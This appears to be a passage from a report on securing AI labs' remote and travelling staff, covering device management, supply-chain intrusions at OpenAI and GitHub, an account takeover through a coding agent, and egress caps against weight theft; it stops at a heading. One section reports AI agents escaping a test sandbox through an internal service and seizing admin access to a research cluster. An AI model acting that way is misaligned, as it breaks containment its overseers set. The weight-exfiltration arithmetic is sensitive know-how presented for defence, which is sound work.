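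### Time tracking on xAI tutors' computers

Some staff at AI companies work on their own computers. In July 2025 xAI told the tutors who train its chatbot Grok to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time. Tutors without a company computer were told to install it on their personal computers by 11 July, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider. xAI said it would use Hubstaff only to monitor websites and applications during working hours. The program also tracked keystrokes and mouse movements, and tutors had to let it take screenshots.

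People Matters' *Elon Musk xAI pushes staff to install surveillance software on personal laptops* reports that xAI let tutors who were worried about privacy keep their personal files separate by creating a user profile for work or putting a $50 monthly technology stipend towards a new laptop. The stipend would take a year to cover a $600 laptop.

Several tutors objected on the company's Slack. One called the software "surveillance disguised as productivity", and dozens of colleagues reacted in support. That tutor reportedly resigned, although *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy* (Stephens, 2025) mentions only a threat to resign. After Business Insider asked xAI for comment, the company kept the tracking requirement but told tutors they could wait to install Hubstaff until they received a company laptop.

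xAI introduced Hubstaff to log hours, evaluate performance and study how tutors handled their tasks. It would be unfair to fault the program for failing at security, which was not its stated purpose. But a lab might be tempted to count it as a safeguard. David Lowe, an employment lawyer, told Business Insider that xAI could cite the protection of trade secrets as a reason for using it.

The time tracker Hubstaff would have done little against the Disney or LastPass intrusions. It does not track activity outside working hours, when people are most likely to install private software. Its screenshots don't show malware copying tokens in the background, or a thief using those tokens on another computer. It also doesn't install updates, remove malware or encrypt the disk. It might catch a tutor pasting company material into an unapproved website during a shift, but its screenshots are new copies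 of the tutor's work that someone has to protect.

The alternatives xAI offered were more useful for security. A separate user profile can keep some simple malware away from work files, but not malware that has taken over the whole computer. A new laptop used only for work would avoid the risk from private downloads, even if nobody managed it. Waiting for a company laptop was better still, assuming xAI managed the laptops it issued.

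xAI was still hiring tutors to work on personal devices six months later. In xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor* (2026), a job advert posted in January, the only condition for a personal computer is that it be a Chromebook, a Mac with macOS 11 or later, or a machine with Windows 10 or later. Microsoft had ended standard support for Windows 10 the previous October, so a computer could meet the condition without receiving regular security updates. xAI may set further conditions after hiring. Tutors also have a different job from researchers, and the advert says nothing about how xAI's researchers work. But it does ask tutors to curate training data, some of which could end up on those computers.

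## What company-managed devices stop and what they miss

Labs usually replace a personal laptop with one that they buy, set up and control from a central system. They can add several other protections, each of which works at a different point in an intrusion. An encrypted disk, for example, protects the data on a laptop that a researcher leaves on a train, but not against a malicious program that she installs.

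| Protection | Stage it interrupts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Central management, which installs updates and enforces settings | Entry through a known software flaw | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| A list of approved software and browser extensions | Installation of malware | A malicious version of an approved program |
| Malware detection | Malware searching the device or contacting its operator | New or very fast malware |
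| Disk encryption | Reading files from a lost or stolen laptop | Malware on a laptop that its owner has unlocked |
| A hardware login key | Password theft through a fake login page | Theft of the session token after login |
| A check of the device's condition before each connection | Use of stolen credentials on another computer | An intruder working through the victim's own laptop |

Besides scanning for viruses, malware detection software on company devices usually records what programs do and flags suspicious behaviour, such as a newly installed tool reading the browser's saved passwords. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at level 1 for every machine that stores insights or administers the systems that do. They also want the security team to be able to block a threat centrally. But the software can only react once malware has started to run, and copying a few session tokens takes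 seconds, so detection may come too late to prevent the theft. It can still give the lab time to cancel the tokens.

A hardware login key is a small device that a researcher plugs in or taps to prove who she is. It responds only to the real site's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. This makes it much stronger than a code or a phone approval, which a caller can talk someone into giving away. The key doesn't protect the session token that the site issues after she logs in.

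The device-condition check is the main defence against stolen tokens. It typically works like this:

1. When the lab enrols a laptop, it stores a cryptographic key on it, ideally in a chip that never releases the key.
2. When the researcher opens a service such as the code repository, the service requires proof that her laptop holds the key.
3. The service looks up the laptop's latest health report, which covers matters such as encryption, updates and malware detection.
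4. If the report meets the lab's rules, the service lets her in.

A thief who copies her token to another computer fails at step 2 only if the service repeats the check after login. If it checks only when she logs in each morning, a token stolen at noon will work on any computer until it expires. A thief who controls the laptop itself can pass every step, because the key is on it and its health report may look normal. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine the device's condition with the person's role, project and location, which would at least limit such a thief to what that researcher can open.

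These protections do little against a researcher who decides to steal. No laptop setting will prevent her from photographing her screen with a phone. Anthropic's published standard for ASL-3, the third tier of its safety scale, has a similar limit. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its ASL-3 protections for model weights included control over the software on staff devices and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. It designed these measures to stop attackers who don't work for a state. That same month Anthropic narrowed the standard, excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

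### Two devices at OpenAI

In May 2026 malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices through TanStack, an open-source collection of code for building web applications. Developers usually download such code with a package manager, a program that also fetches any other code it depends on. On 11 May a hacking group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware was a self-spreading worm that searched for credentials.

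The two devices were probably company laptops. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes them as employee devices in the company's "corporate environment", and The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* calls them corporate laptops. OpenAI was also changing package manager settings across its devices at the time, so it must have managed these two at least partly.

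The affected devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. One setting was a minimum release age, which makes the package manager ignore any version that has not been public for a set time. The delay helps because outsiders often discover malicious versions quickly. SecurityWeek reports that in an earlier attack on Axios, another widely used software tool, the malicious versions were public for only a few hours. A 24-hour wait would have kept them off any device that enforced it. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so a lab needs a way to let those through.

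OpenAI was also introducing software to check where new packages came from, but that may have been less useful here. The Next Web explains that the attackers had hijacked TanStack's own release process, so the malicious versions carried valid proof that they came from TanStack. Checking a package's origin doesn't reveal whether someone tampered with it before release.

OpenAI did not disclose whether the two devices had malware detection, encrypted disks or hardware login keys, or how it discovered the malicious activity. The incident is therefore good evidence for a minimum release age but provides little evidence about the rest of the table. Disk encryption and hardware keys would probably not have helped, since the malware ran on machines already in use and took credentials from code repositories.

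The malware got into some of the internal repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed the theft of "limited credential material" and found no theft of other information or code, and no later misuse of the credentials. The repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers and phones use to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI decided to replace them as a precaution, so users of its Mac apps had to update by 12 June.

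OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended the users' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted new code releases and hired an outside forensics firm. It said it would keep investing in checks on outside code, but gave no date by which every device would have the new settings.

The missing settings show how a gap can open while a lab is improving its security. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) appeared on 10 April, 31 days before the TanStack attack. OpenAI had sped up the new controls because of Axios but was introducing them in stages, so for some weeks it knowingly allowed devices that didn't meet its new standard, in effect as exceptions with a planned end. A device-condition check could have kept these devices out of the repositories until they had the new settings, but on the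 first day it would have locked out nearly every developer. A lab could instead start by requiring the new settings immediately from the few people who can reach its signing certificates.

Labs also run outside code in places other than staff devices. In the Axios attack, the malicious version ran in an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, according to a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. A minimum release age has to apply to such jobs as well, or malware can get in through them.

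### An approved extension at GitHub

The TanStack attack also led to a much larger theft at GitHub. In the wake of the TanStack compromise, attackers hacked a developer of Nx Console, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension*. A malicious version of the extension then infected a GitHub employee's device. GitHub detected the intrusion on 18 May, a week after the TanStack release. By then the attacker had copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026).

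A list of approved extensions might not have prevented this, because Nx Console was a genuine tool and a list that included it by name would also have allowed the malicious version. The lab has to approve particular versions and test each update before staff receive it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a list at level 2, but only for browser extensions, and GitHub's intruder used a code editor extension. At level 3 they add fixed versions of outside code and a separate environment for copying other people's repositories. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could feasibly attack through shared software, so a lab has reason to adopt these measures early.

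GitHub lost far more than OpenAI, although its intrusion began on one device and OpenAI's on two, so the number of infected devices is a poor measure of the damage. The public accounts don't establish why GitHub lost more. The employees may have had different levels of access, or OpenAI may have reacted faster.

### OpenAI accounts taken over without a laptop

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code without compromising any employee's device. They published their account in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They first took control of the server for OpenAI's public help forum through a flaw in the software that processed uploaded images.

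Customers and employees could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system let the researchers turn those forum logins into sessions on ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Trent (2026) points out in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that an employee who had signed in to the forum didn't have to click on anything for this to work.

Through one employee's Codex account, which was connected to GitHub, rootxharsh and colleagues proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository. This proved they had access, and they stopped testing. They believe they could have gone further, because staff could also connect services such as Slack and email. OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

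*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the repository held the company's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI says it did not hold the model weights. The researchers say they deliberately avoided learning anything sensitive. Their work demonstrates a way to reach the code, but nobody has shown that a thief used it.

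Most protections on a managed laptop would have been irrelevant. Malware detection on the employee's laptop would have found nothing, because the attack took place on servers. A hardware key would not have stopped the sign-in to the forum, because the right person was signing in. A device-condition check might have worked if OpenAI had applied it to employees' ChatGPT and Codex sessions, since the researchers were not using an enrolled laptop. A check on GitHub alone would probably have failed, because Codex reached the repository through its own connection and not from the employee's laptop.

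Coding agents therefore create a problem that device rules were not designed for. If a researcher connects an agent to her repositories, anyone who takes over her agent account can use her access from anywhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disallow "nonlocal" AI coding assistants at level 4, which would presumably exclude agents that run on remote servers, a heavy restriction for companies whose engineers rely on them. A milder option is to give an agent access only to the repository that a task requires, and withdraw it afterwards. Trent recommends separating forum accounts from staff's work accounts, which would have broken the chain at OpenAI.

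AI has also made this kind of attack cheaper. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write the code that exploited the image flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions, but Opus 5 produced a working version within hours of its release. Trent puts the AI bill at under $3,000 for the team's wider search, which also covered Slack, Meta and others. That figure is well within the $10,000 that RAND assigns to a level 2 attacker, but it excludes months of work by three skilled people.

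### Ways to keep a personal device

Some researchers will want to keep using their own phone or laptop. A lab can limit what reaches the device, mainly through a work profile, a remote desktop or browser access. All of these reduce the number of files on the device, but they do much less to protect the session and what is on the screen.

A work profile is a separate area on a phone with its own apps and storage. The lab can require a passcode for it, stop staff from copying text into private apps, block screenshots of work apps and delete the area when someone leaves. The lab can't access the owner's personal photos and messages. The separation protects work data well from an ordinary private app that collects too much data. It fails if malware takes over the operating system, because the malware can then read both areas, including the session tokens in the work apps. Blocking screenshots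 also doesn't prevent someone from photographing the screen with a second phone.

With a remote desktop, the work happens on a company computer, and the personal laptop only displays that computer's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Code and documents stay on the company computer as long as the lab disables file transfer and the shared clipboard. Malware on the laptop can still record the screen and the keystrokes. It may also steal the session or operate the company computer while the researcher is away.

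The risk from screen recording depends on what the researcher can open. If a screen shows 3,000 characters and changes every second, displaying a terabyte would take more than ten years, so recording the screen is an impractical way to steal a leading model's weights. A 300-line training script, however, might fit on six screens. A remote desktop therefore protects reasonably well against bulk copying but poorly against the theft of insights.

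The lab can try to block screen capture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for limits on capturing, printing and copying in remote-access environments at level 3. But on a personal laptop, the software that enforces the block runs on a machine the attacker may control. At the same level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar personal devices from insight work, even where a remote desktop would be technically possible.

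Browser-only access is the easiest option to set up and the weakest. The researcher signs in to a website from whatever computer she has, and the lab may block downloads. But the session token is stored in a browser that the lab doesn't manage, and any extension with permission to read web pages can copy the text on them. Cutting sessions from twelve hours to one helps a little because a stolen token expires sooner, but a thief who acts immediately needs only a few minutes. LastPass allowed this kind of access to its password vaults, with the results described earlier.

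Browser-only access is good enough for booking leave or filing expenses, and a work profile is good enough for a calendar and routine messages. A remote desktop could be acceptable for running tests whose code and results would be of little use to a rival. But for someone who reads unpublished training methods every day, all three options leave the most valuable material visible on a device whose security the lab can't verify.

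### The privacy objection

Many people reasonably object to their employer managing a phone they own. Full management can reveal which apps they have installed, and that list may point to an illness, a religion or a search for another job. If the lab can erase the whole phone, a mistake could destroy family photos. The owner also can't easily check which powers the lab has turned on, or know whether it will add more later. xAI's tutors raised a related complaint about Hubstaff, a program that took screenshots, which ordinary device management doesn't need to do.

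A lab can reply that a work profile hides private apps and data from the employer. This answers much of the objection, but it weakens security. The owner installs games and opens links from strangers on the private side of the phone, and the lab can't check that side for malware because it has promised not to look there.

Staff who choose to use their own phones can fairly be said to agree to company management only if they have a real alternative. If a researcher needs a phone to log in and the lab doesn't supply one, she can refuse management only by giving up part of her job.

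A company phone is the better answer. At an assumed $600 each, phones for 1,000 researchers would cost $600,000, less than 1 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The lab could manage the phones fully without learning anything about its employees' private lives, as long as staff kept private accounts off them. But people dislike carrying two phones, and some will go back to discussing work on their personal ones.

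Many researchers may not need a work phone, because they can log in with a hardware key and read email on the company laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab could ban email on phones entirely at level 3. A researcher who works this way has no company data or credentials on her own phone, so the lab has no reason to manage it.

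## Reaching GPU clusters and model weights from home

A researcher with a company laptop can still take it home and use it to work on clusters of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI). These clusters are often far from any office too. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to be near the data centres, because none of them want to. A researcher in the office therefore also works on the cluster remotely, and working from home changes only the first part of the route to it.

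### The route from laptop to cluster

A session from home typically works like this:

1. The researcher's laptop connects to the internet through her home router.
2. She logs in to the lab's identity service with a password and a hardware key, and receives a session token.
3. An access gateway, often a virtual private network (VPN), sets up an encrypted connection between the laptop and the lab's internal network. It may check the laptop's condition first.
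4. She asks the scheduler, the software that assigns work to the cluster's machines, to show her a job or start one. The scheduler looks up what her role allows.
5. The job runs on the GPUs under an account of its own and reads code, data and sometimes weights from storage.
6. Logs and results travel back to her screen.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes a similar arrangement. The company's identity service checked for unusual logins and could prompt for more proof of identity when a session seemed risky. Researchers connected through a VPN, and role-based rules limited what each could do on the cluster.

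An attacker gains something at every link, but some links are worth far more than others.

| Link | What an attacker who controls it gains | What an office adds |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Everything on the screen, and the power to act as the researcher while she is logged in | Locked doors, and colleagues who would notice a stranger at her desk |
| Home router | The timing and volume of her connections, but not their content if the encryption holds | A network that the lab manages and monitors |
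| Account or session token | Her permissions, from any computer the gateway accepts | A location the lab can insist on for sensitive actions |
| Gateway | A position inside the network from which to try other systems | Little, if office staff use the same gateway |
| Scheduler | Control over many people's jobs | Nothing |
| Running job | Whatever the job's account can read, which may be more than the researcher can | Nothing |

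Someone who controls the researcher's home router can cut off her connection or probe her laptop for software flaws, but can't read her work. A stolen login is much more dangerous because the thief can use it from anywhere. Intruders have used stolen logins to get into university clusters.

The gateway has to accept connections from the internet, so a flaw in its software could let an attacker in without anyone's password. The attacker could then open the storage, the scheduler and the code repository if those systems trust every request from the internal network. Checking the user's identity at each system would prevent most of that access.

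### What a home lacks

Where the researcher works matters mainly for the laptop and the login, and makes little difference to the last three links in the table.

A lab can refuse certain requests unless they come from an office network. A thief in another country who has stolen a researcher's session token would then also have to get into that network or take over a computer already on it. If the lab allows the same requests from home, it loses this barrier, because it can't easily tell one home connection from another. Working in the office also lets colleagues confirm unusual requests in person. An engineer there can ask the person at the next desk for access to the weights. At home she sends a message, which someone who has taken over her account could also do. The approver could regain some of that assurance by calling her on a number they already know.

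The strictest proposals rule out homes entirely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a first draft of requirements for RAND's level 5, cuts the protected network off from the internet. A lab could connect an office in San Francisco to the network only if the rooms met standards based on those for handling American government secrets. The rooms would need soundproofed walls and interlocking entrance doors, and could have no windows unless safety codes required them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would have to stay outside, and two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times.

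### Laptops in cafés

There is little public evidence of where researchers work. The Washington Times (2024) interviewed the heads of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, said that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Gladstone had also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

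These claims are second-hand. Gladstone would not say which labs they concerned, to protect its sources. Harris gave no count and didn't say whether the laptops belonged to the labs or whether staff were connected to a cluster. Leading models are too large to run on a laptop, so the models were probably small and might have been public anyway. Google DeepMind replied in general terms that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department, with which Gladstone had coordinated its investigation, said the assessment did not necessarily reflect the government's views.

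Even so, the claims are plausible and fit Thiergart's later remark that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. They show that some insiders were worried about careless remote work in 2024, but they can't establish how common such work was. Labs have since changed their rules.

A café is riskier than a home because strangers can read the screen or take an unlocked laptop when its owner steps away. The VPN protects the connection about as well over the café's Wi-Fi as it does at home.

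### Four permissions

"Cluster access" can mean permission to view results, start jobs, run a model, or read and copy its weights. Someone who steals a login gets every permission the lab has attached to it. If the lab grants all of these together, the thief can copy the weights even if the login's owner only needed to view results.

Researchers at home most often need to view results, such as whether a model's error rate is still falling. The lab can show these on a read-only page. Results can still be sensitive, because a rival could learn from a chart comparing two training methods which one works, and error logs may include pieces of code.

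Permission to **start jobs** may let an engineer restart a failed training run with code the lab has already approved, or let a researcher test a new idea with code nobody else has seen. If the researcher's job can read the weights, her code can copy them, even if the lab has forbidden her to open the file directly. Permission to run arbitrary code on a machine that holds weights is therefore close to permission to copy them.

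Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by dividing the cluster. Only "weight enclaves" hold the most capable models, and all code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Researchers can try out ideas quickly in the rest of the protected network. This division would also help a lab that is far below level 5 and lets people work from home. It could allow experiments with small models from home, and let the on-call engineer restart, but not change, approved jobs in the enclave.

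Running a model means sending it questions and receiving answers. Someone who studies how an unreleased model behaves may reasonably do this from home. A thief with the same access could use the model, possibly without the public version's safeguards, and could train another model on its answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) notes that models trained this way usually perform much worse than the original. The thief also loses access when the lab cancels the login, whereas someone who has copied the weights can keep using them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes separate protections for each case: encryption and approval by several people for stored weights, and rate limits and monitoring for staff who reach a model through an interface.

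Programs need to **read or copy weights** far more often than people do. Training a model, running it and studying its internal workings all require direct access to the weights. But the researcher who starts the work usually needs only the results, such as a chart of which parts of the model respond to a certain word. Someone occasionally has to move weights to another data centre, but the lab can schedule this during office hours.

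Researchers working from home therefore need permission to view results, and often limited permission to start jobs and run a model. They almost never need a copy of the weights. The hardest case is the engineer who repairs a training run at night, because she may need to change code that can access the weights. Even then, a colleague can approve her change before it runs.

### How long it takes to copy a model

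A lab can also make the weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for home broadband, copying them takes about 44 hours, so a thief could start on Friday evening and finish before Monday. If the lab limits the transfer rate to 1 megabit a second, the same copy takes about 185 days.

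A file of training code might be only 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. At the slower speed it leaves in 0.08 seconds.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Weights, compressed 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Weights, compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
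| Training code | 10 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.08 seconds |

The compressed rows rely on results from Brown and colleagues. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of up to four, but those models have to work immediately. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, then retrained it on a tiny fraction of the original amount of data. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.6 percent.

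The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a much larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed little even under very heavy compression, which suggests that larger models may be easier to compress. But they did not show that a model compressed this far still worked after repair. The 16-fold result also comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than the one in the example. A lab should still plan for substantial compression, since a thief has a strong incentive to improve the technique.

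The 185-day figure also assumes that the limit applies to all outbound connections combined. If ten connections each allow 1 megabit a second, a thief who can use them all needs less than 19 days, so the lab has to cap the total. It also has to keep the weights on machines whose outbound traffic is capped, because the cap doesn't protect a copy on a researcher's laptop or on a drive that someone carries out of the building.

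Finally, a slow transfer only helps if somebody notices it or the model loses its value in the meantime. A connection of 1 megabit a second carries almost 4 terabytes a year, enough for nearly two copies of the model. Brown and colleagues assume that a defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, so that a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p*, the daily chance of detection, is 1 percent, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16 percent chance of finishing undetected. Compression to 12 days raises this to about 89 percent. Real detection is less regular, because a lab might notice the theft on the first day or have no way of seeing it at all. But by shortening the theft, compression weakens detection as well as the speed limit.

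Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data, so that it holds even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected. They say this works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. Otherwise, the lab needs another control.

Text is far smaller than model weights. One megabit a second can carry about 40 pages of plain text every second, far more than a research team can read. A public service with millions of users needs much more, and a strict cap would slow it down. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text, which shrinks more easily than weights do. It also suggests having the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full reply. Research clusters have fewer users, so labs could probably cap their outbound traffic more tightly than that of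 the machines that serve customers.

Limits on data transfer do little to protect insights. Any limit loose enough to let a researcher read an error log from home also lets out a training script. Even if the lab cut the transfer rate a thousandfold, to 1 kilobit a second, a 10-kilobyte script could still be copied out in 80 seconds. To protect insights, a lab has to restrict which projects a person can open from home.

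### OpenAI's controls since 2024

According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its research systems could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. This makes it harder for a thief to send a stolen file to their own server, but it doesn't limit how much data can go to an approved address.

The company had also built a service called AccessManager to handle permissions. Staff needed approval from more than one person to access storage that contained weights, and permissions for sensitive systems expired unless someone renewed them. AccessManager used GPT-4 to suggest a narrow role for each request, so that staff would not rely on broad ones, and people checked the suggestions.

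OpenAI considered exceptions to these rules "vital" in some cases, provided that they came with "compensating controls" (substitute protections). That condition is sensible, but OpenAI gave no examples, so outsiders can't judge how good the substitutes were or whether any exceptions covered work from home.

OpenAI later appears to have tightened access further. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that the company had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, which would prevent anyone from logging in to them from home, and had introduced fingerprint scans for access to sensitive labs. The report also presents blocking internet connections by default as a new measure, but OpenAI had already described this for its research environment a year earlier. OpenAI may have extended the rule to more systems, or the press may have reported an old measure as new.

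These controls protect the cluster and the weights much better than they protect the company's code. In July 2026, outside researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository through an employee's coding agent, without needing access to the cluster.

### Anthropic's limits and approvals

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these egress controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other measures. Anthropic hoped to eventually set the limits low enough that copying the weights before someone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they were not that low in May 2025. Setting the limits had already been useful, because it required Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems.

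*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) later cited Anthropic as a company that used egress limits to obtain strong guarantees against theft, which goes further than Anthropic's own description. The paper's practical advice is more useful. It recommends quotas and fixed formats for all outgoing data, and says servers should send messages only in reply to incoming requests.

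Anthropic also requires an employee who wants access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This is a strong defence against someone who has stolen one researcher's login, whether from her home or elsewhere.

Two-person approval works less well if the same attack reaches both people. The malicious software package that infected two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 shows how easily this could happen when colleagues use the same tools. Approvers may also agree out of habit, particularly if they receive many requests and have never seen a bad one. A thief who controls the requester's laptop can wait until she is granted access for a genuine reason, then use that access alongside her. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two people to come from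 the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, which helps against a dishonest employee but not against a compromised laptop.

Automatic expiry reduces the remaining risk. If an engineer needs access to weights for two hours a week, a permission that expires after two hours is available to a thief for about 1 percent of the week, instead of all 168 hours. Combined with an egress limit, expiry also restricts how much data can leave. In two hours, a connection of 100 megabits a second carries 90 gigabytes, which is less than a twentieth of the uncompressed model and less than the 125 gigabytes of the version compressed 16-fold. However, the expiry has to end transfers already under way, and it can't remove a copy the thief has made elsewhere inside the lab.

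Anthropic's standard leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines to include anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. That includes an ordinary researcher with a valid reason to ask for the weights, so the standard doesn't cover theft by her, although it does cover a criminal who steals her login.

Anthropic also acknowledged in 2025 that some staff or systems were outside its controls. Its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" and tracking how quickly it closed them. It did not say how many exceptions it had or whether any involved remote access.

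It is less clear what applies now. Anthropic reserved the right to switch the measures off if it found that a model did not need them. It also released a third version of the policy behind them in February 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic probably kept its egress limits and two-person rule, given how much more capable its models have become. But the 2025 statements show what it had built by then, and they can't confirm how strict the limits are today.

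### AI agents inside the cluster

Labs now run AI agents on their clusters, both to do research and to test what the agents can do, and a gateway does little to stop agents that are already inside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that did, and they found a way to make that service send requests for them. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

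The agents didn't need a researcher's laptop or a connection from her home. If the systems in a cluster accept every request from inside it, they will accept requests from an agent that has left its test environment and from a thief who has come through the gateway with a stolen login. To defend against both, each system has to check which account sent a request and whether that account needs the access requested.

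The incident also shows a weakness in lists of approved destinations. The internal service had a legitimate reason to connect to the internet, and the agents used it to reach the internet themselves. A cap on the total volume of data would have worked only if it also covered that service.

Researchers working from home can leave agents running while they sleep. An agent that uses its owner's account can do everything she can, without her watching. A separate account with narrow, temporary permissions would limit the damage. Thiergart and colleagues propose that experiments written and run by AI models be confined to closed-off environments outside the weight enclaves.

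After a security incident, OpenAI said it was restricting internet access and adding controls on access to weights. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the company also uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. The same search could find researchers whose logins give them more access from home than their work requires.

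## Travelling with work devices and access

A researcher abroad connects to the cluster the same way as one working from home, but more people can handle her laptop or read its screen, and some of them have legal power over her. Her bookings and the conference programme also show where she will be and when.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel under physical access to devices in other locations. If a lab guards its offices well, an attacker can instead target an employee's laptop at home, in a public place or in a hotel room. They write that countries often get into people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers can reach devices left in hotel rooms. They describe known methods but give no counts, so a lab can't tell from these claims how often this happens to AI researchers. Researchers do travel a lot, though, and their laptops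 often hold code and documents.

### Borders and foreign law

Disk encryption protects a laptop from a thief but not from an official who can make its owner unlock it. American border officers, for example, search some travellers' phones and laptops without a warrant. A visitor who refuses to unlock a device may lose it for weeks or be refused entry. After a long flight, few travellers would choose well between exposing a training script and missing a conference, so the lab should decide before the trip whether they should unlock their devices if asked.

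The simplest option is to send the researcher with nothing worth inspecting. Wiping a device during a border inspection is a poor substitute. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) links to an August headline about an American who faced felony charges after wiping his phone with a "duress" password during a border search. A lab that remotely erased a laptop while an officer was holding it could put its employee in similar legal trouble.

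If an officer takes a researcher's laptop out of her sight, the lab should assume that someone has copied its files and session tokens. The lab can end her sessions and replace her credentials, but only after she reports what happened, which may be hours later.

Travelling staff are subject to local legal powers throughout their stay, not only at the airport. Local police may be able to demand a password, and a court may be able to order a hotel or phone company to hand over records. Staff with relatives in the country may also face pressure through them. Reducing what anyone can open from that country would be fairer and more effective than distrusting staff of certain nationalities.

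### Hotel rooms and borrowed networks

An attacker can learn from a conference programme when a speaker will be on stage, and so when the laptop in her hotel room is likely to be unattended. Encryption is only a partial defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone with physical access can install a hardware keylogger or a hidden program that gives them access later. The laptop then looks normal, and the attacker waits for her to type the password. She can carry the laptop with her, but then she might leave it under a chair at a dinner or reception.

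Attackers can also use conferences as a pretext for giving people infected media or devices. Participants in a scientific conference in Houston received the proceedings by post on CDs that also contained malware. USB cables with hidden chips now cost as little as $180, so a borrowed charger is a risk too. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in a brand of control panel then common in hotels and conference rooms. An attacker could have used the flaws for covert monitoring, though this was a demonstrated weakness rather than a known theft.

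A VPN protects a researcher's connection over hotel Wi-Fi, but many hotels show a sign-in page before the VPN can connect. An attacker who controls the network could use that page to offer a fake software update. Connecting through a company phone avoids this page. Some countries also block or restrict VPNs, which may tempt a researcher with a deadline to work without one.

Travel also weakens the lab's monitoring. A login from Singapore is normally suspicious for a researcher who lives in San Francisco, but not during a week when she is in Singapore. If a thief steals her token there and uses it nearby, the logins look much like hers. The lab can limit this risk by allowing logins from one country for specific dates and blocking them again when she returns.

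### Screens in public

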